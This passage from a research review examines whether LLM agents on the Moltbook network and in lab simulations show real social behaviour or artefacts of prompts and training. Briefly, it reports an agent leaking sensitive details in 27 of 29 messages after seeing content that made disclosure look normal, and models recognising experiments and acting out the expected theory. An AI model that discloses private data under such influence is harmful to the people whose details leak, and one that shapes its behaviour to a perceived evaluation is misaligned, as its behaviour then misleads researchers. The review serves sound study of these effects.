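The study did not compare the fall with what happens after an ordinary post. It also found that agents drifted away from their descriptions during their first week, whatever votes they received. First posts are often introductions, which resemble a profile. In the dataset, 57.2% of posts were mbc-20 commands, so any agent that began posting them would have moved a long way from its description.

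The two studies conflict less than their summaries do. Li and colleagues measured whether agents moved towards their own popular posts, while Feng and colleagues measured how much agents posted and how far they moved from their profiles. An agent can post more and move away from its profile without imitating its own popular posts. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) lists a shift towards upvoted patterns as a known finding about Moltbook, but Feng and colleagues did not test for one.

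To settle the question, researchers could calculate net progress on MoltNet's longer data. They could also repeat MoltNet's comparisons around a randomly chosen post from each agent. If the same changes appeared around those posts, upvotes would not be the cause.

Agents do seem to respond to the text they read. Feng and colleagues found that 13.7% of comments were hostile when the post was hostile, compared with 3.6% otherwise, although a contentious topic could explain the hostility in both posts and comments. *Got a Secret?* (2026), which studies privacy among agents, reports an extreme case in which an agent revealed sensitive details in 27 of 29 messages after seeing content that made such disclosure look normal. These effects come from text in an agent's prompt and may disappear once that text is gone. Li and colleagues looked instead for changes that lasted over the next ten or twenty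 posts.

### When Moltbook changed the instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over the 40 days to 9 March. They also compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found six changes whose effects they could measure.

| Date | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit on comments | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Agents wake every 30 minutes | Share of posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32% |
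| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first day | New agents' first-day actions fell by 88% |
| 14 February | Ban on crypto promotion in the main submolt | Crypto posts there fell by 83% |
| 25 February | Puzzle before posts become public, looser rules on following | Daily posts rose by 160%, and the spam rate nearly doubled |
| About 1 March | New checklist | Daily posts fell by 48% |

They conclude that agents obey hard limits and the steps in the checklist but ignore general advice. Before March, for instance, the files included advice to upvote good posts, but the checklist had no step for upvoting, and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes.

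Some of the effects in the table are less clear than they look. New agents' comments fell from about 29 on the first day to 0.4, far below the new limit of 20, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. The mbc-20 flood came a day later and may have brought in many accounts that only posted commands. Crypto posts in the main submolt fell by 83% after the ban, but their share of posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so most of the drop came from a general decline in posting.

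The March checklist was the best test of whether agents would hold conversations if told to. It made responding to activity on their own posts the first priority. Four days later, post authors were taking part in 12.7% of their threads, down from 13.1%. The checklist also added a step to upvote enjoyable content, but the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. Four days is a short trial, but the results so far don't support the idea that agents will adopt any behaviour put on the checklist.

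*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents on Moltbook as following SOUL.md, one of their own files, much more than social feedback. It adds that an agent with permission can edit this file. Such an agent could make something it learned from others permanent by writing it into SOUL.md, which would be socialization in the full sense. Public posts don't record these edits, so the large studies would have missed them unless the edits changed what the agent posted.

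### Who was behind the viral posts?

Ning Li's timing method relies on the heartbeat, the timer that wakes an agent. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person can tell it to post at any moment. Li measured how even the intervals were with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the mean gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 15 hours, which have the same mean, give about 1.6.

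Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and values above 1 as a sign of human prompting. By this rule, 26.5% of the 7,807 authors with at least three posts were autonomous, 36.8% were human-prompted and the rest were unclear. Another 14,213 authors had too few posts to classify.

Li then searched for the first post on each of six themes that had made headlines. The first posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from authors with irregular timing. The first anti-human post came from an author in the unclear range. The first posts about a secret language and "my human" came from authors who had posted too little to classify. Moltbook's own skill file already included a prompt for the "my human" theme, "share something you helped your human with today".

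Li concludes from this that people overwhelmingly drove the viral stories. The timing evidence is too weak to support so strong a claim. Of the six authors who posted first, only four could be classified, and none was in the autonomous group. Four classifiable authors picked at random would have a 29% chance (0.735⁴) of all falling outside that group. The first post to match a keyword also may not be the source of the story. For consciousness, the keywords included "existence" and "awareness", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

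### How reliable is the timing?

An agent can post irregularly without a person prompting it, because it may wake on schedule but decide each time whether to post. If it posts with probability *p* each time it wakes, the coefficient of variation of the intervals between its posts is √(1 − *p*). When *p* is one quarter, the coefficient is 0.87, which is in the unclear range.

Zerhoudi and colleagues applied a similar measure to posts and comments together. Of the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of their study, 99 were irregular. Many of these agents acted more than once a minute, and one carried out 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. No person was typing an instruction for each action. A person may well have written a script to trigger them, but that is a different kind of human influence from telling an agent what to say.

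Li tested the method mainly by using a breach that forced Moltbook offline on 31 January. When the site returned, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were actively running the authors with irregular timing.

The outage itself could have produced much of that difference. Take an agent that posts exactly every four hours, ten times before a 44-hour outage and ten times after it. The one long gap raises its coefficient of variation from 0 to about 1.5, so a perfectly regular agent would count as human-prompted. Li's description of the calculation doesn't mention leaving the outage out. (The stated times put the outage at nearly 68 hours, not 44, which would make the problem worse.)

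Other signals match Li's expectations, but only weakly. Owners with no followers on X, a possible sign of a throwaway account, made up 18.3% of owners in the most regular group and 28.5% in the most irregular. Li also acknowledges having no posts whose origin is certain, so the method's error rate is unknown.

The broader suspicion that humans were involved has better support. Anyone with an agent's key could post in its name, and the exposed database let outsiders do the same. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several of the most viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that never existed. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, although agents can post at any hour. They also found signs of coordination, such as duplicate text or numbered names, in 13.7% of agents.

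### What is left without the human posts

Li's method can't cleanly remove human influence, but it gives a rough picture of how agents behave without it. Threads started by regular authors drew slightly more comments on average than those started by irregular ones (24.8 against 21.8). Across the whole network, 85.9% of first contacts between agents began with one commenting on a new post that had few votes, and less than 1% began with a mention. Agents mostly answered whatever the feed showed them rather than seeking out particular partners.

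Li also claims that human influence halves with every 0.65 levels of replies. The calculation is based largely on the length of posts and replies. In threads that Li classed as human-prompted, length fell from 108 words in the opening post to 19 two levels down, and in autonomous threads it fell from 113 to 22. Replies are shorter than opening posts in both kinds of thread, so the drop in length does not show whether a person's idea survived in the replies.

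The case for a spontaneous religion or an uprising is therefore weaker once human posts are discounted, and the remaining posts still include few two-way exchanges. The complaints about mbc-20 are the most promising sign of a norm, but Feng and colleagues did not check whether people had prompted them. An owner annoyed by spam might well have told an agent to complain.

### After the first months

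Most of the evidence comes from a very short period. Nine of the ten datasets that Feng and colleagues merged end by 11 February. Many agents also left quickly. Of the 53,809 agents with at least five actions in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 92.7% had been silent for more than two days when collection ended, although some may have come back.

*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026) covers a later period, from 19 April to 3 May. In those 15 days, 3,479 authors wrote 202,213 posts. That is about 13,500 a day, not far below the 17,600 a day in early March, but the most active tenth of authors wrote 78% of the posts.

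Cha and Kim studied whether news about AI led agents to speak as a group. They looked for strong identity claims, in which an author spoke as one of the AI agents and did at least two of the following: claimed a shared situation, distinguished agents from others, or said what agents are owed or threatened by. Such claims appeared in 11.9% of posts about legal and policy events and 3.0% of ordinary posts.

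The difference came largely from a few authors. Only 26 of the 227 authors in the comparison made any strong claim. Two of them made 44% of all such claims, and one made 46% of those about legal events. After Cha and Kim adjusted for differences between authors and posts, the effect of legal news was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11). Strong claims didn't attract extra comments, although posts about news events did. The counts are also uncertain, because a second model confirmed only 19 of 50 strong claims the first had identified.

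Cha and Kim compare these authors to the organisers who frame events for human social movements, but note that a few accounts whose prompts made such language more likely would produce the same pattern. Either way, a shared identity had not spread through the platform by May.

However, the smaller population may have made lasting ties more likely. About 13% of the agents that posted, or roughly 450, did so on every one of the 15 days. A few hundred agents that keep appearing in the same feed have a better chance of getting to know each other than tens of thousands that leave within a week of arriving. Testing this would require following those 450 for several months and recording what each one kept in memory about the others.

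## Is the behaviour emergent, or an artefact of training and prompts?

People may have prompted many of the Moltbook posts that made agents look sociable. Laboratory simulations can rule this out, because nobody types anything while they run. But an experimenter still writes the instructions, and the model has already learned a great deal about human society from its training. A pattern that looks social can therefore come from the instructions or the training rather than from contact between agents.

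### One boycott, four explanations

Suppose eight agents share a simulated office for a month. One of them, Petra, presents a colleague's report as her own, and within a week the other seven stop inviting her to join projects. People might well do the same. The table gives four explanations for the agents' behaviour and what each predicts.

| Explanation | How the boycott came about | What it predicts |
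|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The colleague complained, others passed it on, and opinion turned against Petra | Agents that hear nothing from the others keep working with her |
| Human scripts | The model learned from stories in which a group freezes out a cheat | A single agent that reads about the theft avoids her too |
| Prompts | The instructions told agents to choose trustworthy partners | The boycott weakens when researchers remove that line |
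| Similar copies | Seven copies of one model judged the same facts in the same way | Agents that never meet make the same choice, and a mix of models is more divided |

The boycott's resemblance to human behaviour doesn't help us choose between the explanations. People wrote the stories in the training data, and the experimenter who wrote the prompt probably knew how people behave in such situations. Seven similar copies of a model would all draw on the same stories. More than one explanation can also be true. For example, gossip might spread the news while a learned script determines how agents respond.

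Barrie and Törnberg, who raised the training-data objection to the naming game, doubt that disguising a known game is enough, since a model may still recognise its structure. They would prefer a game that no model has seen. They also point out that prior knowledge affects people too. Economics students, for instance, are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium that theory predicts in coordination games. The students' choices are still their own, and a learned script can likewise be a real part of how an agent behaves, but it isn't emergent if each agent follows it alone.

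Copies of the same model can also start out closer to agreement because they are similar. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), agents initially expressed things more similarly than people did, which the study attributes to the agents' shared training. Their influence over several rounds depended on this similarity, but also on how readily they adopted others' wording and how firmly they kept their own.

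### Cues that give the experiment away

Demand characteristics are cues from which a subject can infer what the researcher expects. They can be instructions, like the sentence in Chen's prompt that seemed to invite favouritism, but also leading questions or famous experimental set-ups. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, was responding to unconscious cues from its trainer.

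Language models are especially prone to this problem because they have learned about the classic experiments. A model that recognises a prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs may act as players in the literature do, even without being prompted to.

### The PIMMUR audit

*The PIMMUR Principles* sets out six requirements for simulations of human groups, whose initials form its name.

| Principle | Requirement |
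|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality, values or role |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do, not to totals that the researcher supplies |
| Memory | Agents keep and update a record from one round to the next |
| Minimal control | The prompt contains what the simulation needs and no push towards the expected result |
| Unawareness | The model can't work out the hypothesis from the instructions |
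| Realism | The researchers compare the results with data about people, not just with a theory |

For a version dated January 2026, the researchers selected 42 prominent papers from 2023 to 2025 that used several agents to simulate collective human behaviour, leaving out work on practical tasks such as software engineering. They couldn't access the frameworks behind eight papers, so they assessed the other 34 and report that 90.7% broke at least one principle. However, their table lists three papers as fully compliant, including the Smallville study, so the figure would be 31 of 34, or 91.2%.

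In a test of whether models are unaware of the experiment being run, five models read each paper's instructions and were asked what the simulation was about. They identified the experiment in 47.6% of the 170 cases.

A much larger version followed in September 2026. The team searched four databases for papers published between December 2022 and May 2026 and found 2,575 candidates. Three language models screened them by majority vote, leaving 350 papers that contained 576 studies. On a sample of 100 records, the models' decisions matched those of human reviewers 97% of the time.

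| | January 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed | 34 papers | 576 studies in 350 papers |
| Broke at least one principle | 90.7% | 91.1% |
| Models identified the experiment | 47.6% | 65.2% |
| Prompts judged to steer agents | 65.3% | 50.6% |

The new averages combine topics with very different results. Models identified a study's purpose 84% of the time for conformity studies, but only 25% of the time for open-ended agent societies. The purpose of long simulations with many possible actions therefore seems harder for models to identify, although the open-ended category had only ten studies.

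The figure for steering is less reliable, because the models that judged the prompts disagreed widely. GPT-5.6 Terra rated 28% of prompts free of steering, while Gemini 3.7 Flash rated 73% free of it. The models' agreement with human judges averaged 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models often classed assigned personality traits as steering, but the human judges accepted them as a way to make a population diverse.

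A study counts towards the 91.1% if it breaks any one of the six principles, so the figure doesn't mean that nine in ten findings are wrong. A study could fail on realism alone, for instance, by comparing its results only with a mathematical model. An agent could also recognise an experiment without changing its behaviour because of it. To find out whether the violations mattered, the researchers repeated five experiments under stricter conditions.

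### Two effects that shrank

In one of the five, which was about fake news, two agents started with a false story. Agents then talked to random peers, and each decided whether to believe it. The original prompt said that people often show confirmation bias (a preference for information that fits what they already believe) and that "you should demonstrate a similar tendency". When the researchers deleted this instruction, the share of agents that believed the story fell from 56.1% to 32.8%. Agents had been repeating the instruction in their reasoning. Without it, they more often asked for independent verification. Rewording the rest of the prompt reduced the gap to 16 percentage points.

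The instruction therefore produced much of the effect, but a third of the agents still believed the story without it. The experiment doesn't show how many would have believed the story if they had read it alone.

Another replication tested social balance, the theory that people avoid unbalanced triangles, such as being friends with two people who are enemies. In the original version, three agents learned from the prompt who was whose friend or enemy, then updated their own relationships. In the new version, agents had to infer the relationships from a group discussion, and the share of balanced triangles fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. The original agents often cited the psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory by name in their reasoning. In the new version, an agent with two friends who were enemies typically remarked on the tension but stayed friends with both.

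The researchers also made each change separately. Replacing the labels with conversation made almost no difference, while hiding the purpose reduced balance by 26 percentage points. This is good evidence that the models had recognised a theory and were behaving as it predicts.

Whether the effect vanished, as the paper argues, depends on how much balance chance alone would produce. If each pair has a single tie that is friendly or hostile at random, five of the eight possible triangles (62.5%) count as balanced under the study's rules. The original result would then show no tendency towards balance. If each agent's view of each other agent counts separately, only five of 64 combinations (about 8%) are balanced, and a good deal of balance would have remained under the new design.

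At least one result persisted under stricter conditions. In a simulation of how friendships form, a few agents still attracted far more friends than the rest when agents could no longer see friend counts and had to get to know each other through conversation.

### When the agents themselves are the subject

The PIMMUR paper limits its principles to simulations of people. It excludes studies of whether a particular group of machines shows a behaviour, since such a group need not resemble any human one. A company that runs a hundred identical agents wants to know whether they will exclude one another, even if people in the same position wouldn't, so it isn't a flaw for its test to use identical copies.

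This meets the demand for realism and diverse profiles but leaves open the questions about prompts and recognition. If an agent boycotts Petra because its instructions recommend it, the boycott is still real, and the company should expect the same from any agent with those instructions. The company could also stop the boycott by editing one sentence of the instructions, which might not work if the agents had developed the habit through months of contact.

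### Measuring how far an agent moves

Researchers can measure influence in a single agent instead of inferring it from a group's final state. Dongxu Yang does this in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* with the coupling gain, γ. An agent holds an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 and sees one neighbour's opinion. The experimenter changes only the neighbour's opinion and records the agent's updated opinion each time.

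γ = change in the agent's updated opinion / change in the neighbour's stated opinion

When the neighbour's opinion is varied across several values, γ is the slope of the line through the results. An agent with a γ of 0 ignores its neighbour, and one with a γ of 1 adopts the neighbour's opinion completely.

Suppose an agent called Hugo rates remote work at 40. If his neighbour says 20, he moves to 37, and if the neighbour says 80, he moves to 46. A 60-point difference in the neighbour's opinion changes his by 9 points, so γ is 9/60, or 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 had this value, the lowest of five models. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest, 0.43, at which the same difference would change Hugo's rating by about 26 points. Rephrasing the prompt hardly affected the results.

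A control experiment replaced the neighbour's opinion with a number attributed to nobody. Agents moved about as far towards this number as towards a neighbour's opinion. DeepSeek's gain was 0.47 with a neighbour and 0.50 with the bare number, and Claude's was 0.11 and 0.09. The movement is therefore hard to explain by trust, loyalty or a wish to be accepted. It resembles anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen.

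The interaction would still be real, since one agent's statement changes what another says next, but it wouldn't have to be social in any richer sense. Bito and colleagues' named ballots are better evidence of social pressure, because only the visibility of the vote changed.

### One neighbour and a group

The coupling gain for a single neighbour was a poor predictor of group behaviour. Dongxu Yang also measured how strongly an agent's position moved towards that of a group arguing in ordinary language, then let groups of six discuss an issue.

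| Model | Gain with one neighbour | Pull of a group arguing in words | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | Stayed divided |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | Stayed divided |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | Stayed divided |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | Converged |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | Converged |

The two models that changed their opinions least in response to a single neighbour were the only ones whose groups converged. Across sixteen models, the more strongly a group influenced a model, the closer together opinions tended to end up (r = −0.70, which accounts for about half the variation). Studies therefore have to measure influence in the kind of interaction they are about.

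Agreement can also come from what a model already knows. To detect this, Dongxu Yang started groups with different average opinions and checked whether the final average depended on the starting one. If *m*₀ is the starting average and *p* is the answer the model gives alone, the final average is

m = (1 − κ)m₀ + κp

where κ is 0 if the agents only average their opinions and 1 if the model's own answer takes over. Groups on Qwen3.7 Max that discussed how much of the Earth's surface is water ended at about 71%, the correct figure, wherever they had started. On DeepSeek and Gemini, groups that started with a wrong average kept it. On debatable topics such as remote work, groups on all four models tested stayed within about one point of their starting average.

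A group whose members never change their minds also keeps its starting average, so a κ of 0 is evidence of mutual influence only if the members' opinions have moved closer together.

The same study gives an example of polarisation that depended on the prompt. With no instruction to be biased, two communities with opposite views closed about half the gap between them or more on all five models. When the prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the gap stayed as wide as before.

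### Human totals without human choices

A group can match human data in aggregate without its members behaving like people. For example, ten players would cooperate 40% of the time overall if four always cooperated and six never did, or if all ten cooperated in two rounds out of five.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with people who had played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on one of two networks. Each agent took one person's place. One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. Cooperators earned 7 points from each cooperating neighbour and defectors earned 10, but neither earned anything from a neighbour who defected. The prompts called the two choices "green" and "brown" to make the game harder to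 recognise.

The researchers tried nine open models on the grid and got very different levels of cooperation. They continued with a version of Llama 4 because it came closest to the human results, so its match with the human average is less impressive. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it did with people. The table gives average cooperation, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets.

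| Network | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Grid, neighbours changed every round | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Uneven network, neighbours changed every round | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

Agents differed from one another much less than people did in three of the four conditions. The apparent exception was the uneven network with fixed neighbours, where the full distribution of individual behaviour still matched the human one poorly. Hypothetical players that all cooperated at random with the same probability came closer to the human distribution than the agents did.

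Agents also reacted to their neighbours differently from people. On the grid, agents that had just defected responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite way to human players. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought some results closer to those of people, but it didn't correct these reactions. So the agents reached a similar total by different rules, and a change that raises cooperation among them could fail with people. The similar totals therefore aren't evidence that agents and people share a mechanism, though the mismatch isn't a defect if the study is about the agents themselves.

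### Six controls

After an intervention, *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* also checks that the effect holds across models and wordings and that events appear in the right order in the logs. For agents with memory and roles, six interventions test most of the alternative explanations.

| Control | What the researcher changes | What it suggests if the pattern remains |
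|---|---|---|
| Isolated agents | Agents do the same amount of work without partners | Contact isn't needed |
| Shuffled partners | Messages keep coming, but from a different agent each time | Particular relationships aren't needed |
| Erased memory | Agents meet again without their records | Past dealings aren't needed |
| Hidden audience | Others no longer see what an agent does | It isn't self-presentation |
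| Changed models | The same roles run on other models | It isn't a quirk of one model |
| Repeated runs | The same world starts again several times | It isn't an accident of one history |

An experiment in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) shows that isolated agents should be kept as busy as the others. Eight copies of a Qwen model each received one of two briefs on how to divide a budget, then discussed it for 30 rounds with others that had the same brief. Before and after the discussion, they took an unrelated ten-question personality test. The experiment measured drift as the sum of the changes in five personality scores.

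| What agents did between the tests | Drift, community grants | Drift, workforce budget |
|---|---|---|
| Read a brief, then nothing | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Read a brief, then wrote alone | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Read a brief, then talked to others | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Nothing at all | 1.19 | 0.98 |

In both scenarios, agents that talked drifted about 0.9 points more than agents that only read a brief. But agents that wrote alone showed at least three-quarters of that extra drift, and the remaining difference between writing and talking was not statistically significant (p = 0.14 and 0.39). The title therefore attributes more to social interaction than this comparison supports. The wording of agents' beliefs did depend on partners, becoming more alike within groups that talked but not among agents that wrote alone.

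**Shuffling partners** tests whether an effect depends on a lasting relationship or on contact in general. In half of the conditions in Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' table, neighbours changed every round. People cooperated about 8 percentage points more when their neighbours stayed fixed, both on the grid and in the uneven network. Agents with fixed neighbours cooperated 5 points more on the grid but 5 points less in the uneven network, so lasting neighbours did not consistently increase these agents' cooperation.

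Erasing an agent's memory tests whether its past affects its behaviour, but an agent with an empty record may behave oddly just because the record is empty. Swapping records between agents avoids this problem. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, exchanged memories or personas between an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona and twenty ordinary ones. Either exchange moved the recipient's answers on a set of personality tests about 60% of the way towards the donor's, with memory having slightly more effect than persona. But the authoritarian agent had written its own memories, so they reflected its persona. All twenty pairs also involved that one agent.

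Telling an agent that its messages or vote are confidential is not enough to hide the audience. It is safer to change who actually receives the messages or learns of the vote. Asking agents whether their opinion of the others is positive or negative also reveals what the study measures, so the PIMMUR researchers suggest asking them to write about that opinion instead.

**Changing the model** tests whether a behaviour is a quirk of one system, but most current models have learned from similar text. If they all boycott Petra, they may still be following a script learned from that text. The PIMMUR researchers suggest using models trained only on historical text, which could not have learned about later experiments. Invented material can also help. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) uses made-up labels so that agents can't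 agree just by recalling a correct answer, though they might still share a preference for how a label looks.

None of the six controls tests the wording of the prompt, so researchers should vary that as well. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, 2026) reports that small changes to the persona format and game instructions shifted cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by up to 76 percentage points. The change that caused the 76-point shift in one leading model caused a one-point shift in another. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) distinguishes such changes from changes to the social situation, such as who is connected to whom. A result that depends on the network still holds for some kinds of network, whereas one that depends on the layout of a persona description is probably an artefact.

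**Repeated runs** show which patterns recur. Alisch and colleagues ran the same world of 50 agents ten times. The agents had no assigned goals and chose whom to contact. In every run, they contacted many others early on, then settled into a few lasting pairs. Pairs that formed in at least five of the ten runs were 2.7 times as common as expected from each agent's general sociability. Similarity in personality barely predicted which pairs would last, but pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions when they first met were 24% more likely than average to last.

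A pattern that recurs across runs isn't due to chance, but it may recur because every run uses the same personas and model. The recurring pairs appeared only in the main set-up, not with other models or sets of personas.

The number of runs matters more than the number of agents. In Zheng and colleagues' data, eight agents from one run could provide as little information as about four independent agents. A permutation test comparing three runs with three others cannot reach the usual 5% significance level. The labels can be assigned in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. With four runs on each side, it is about 0.03.
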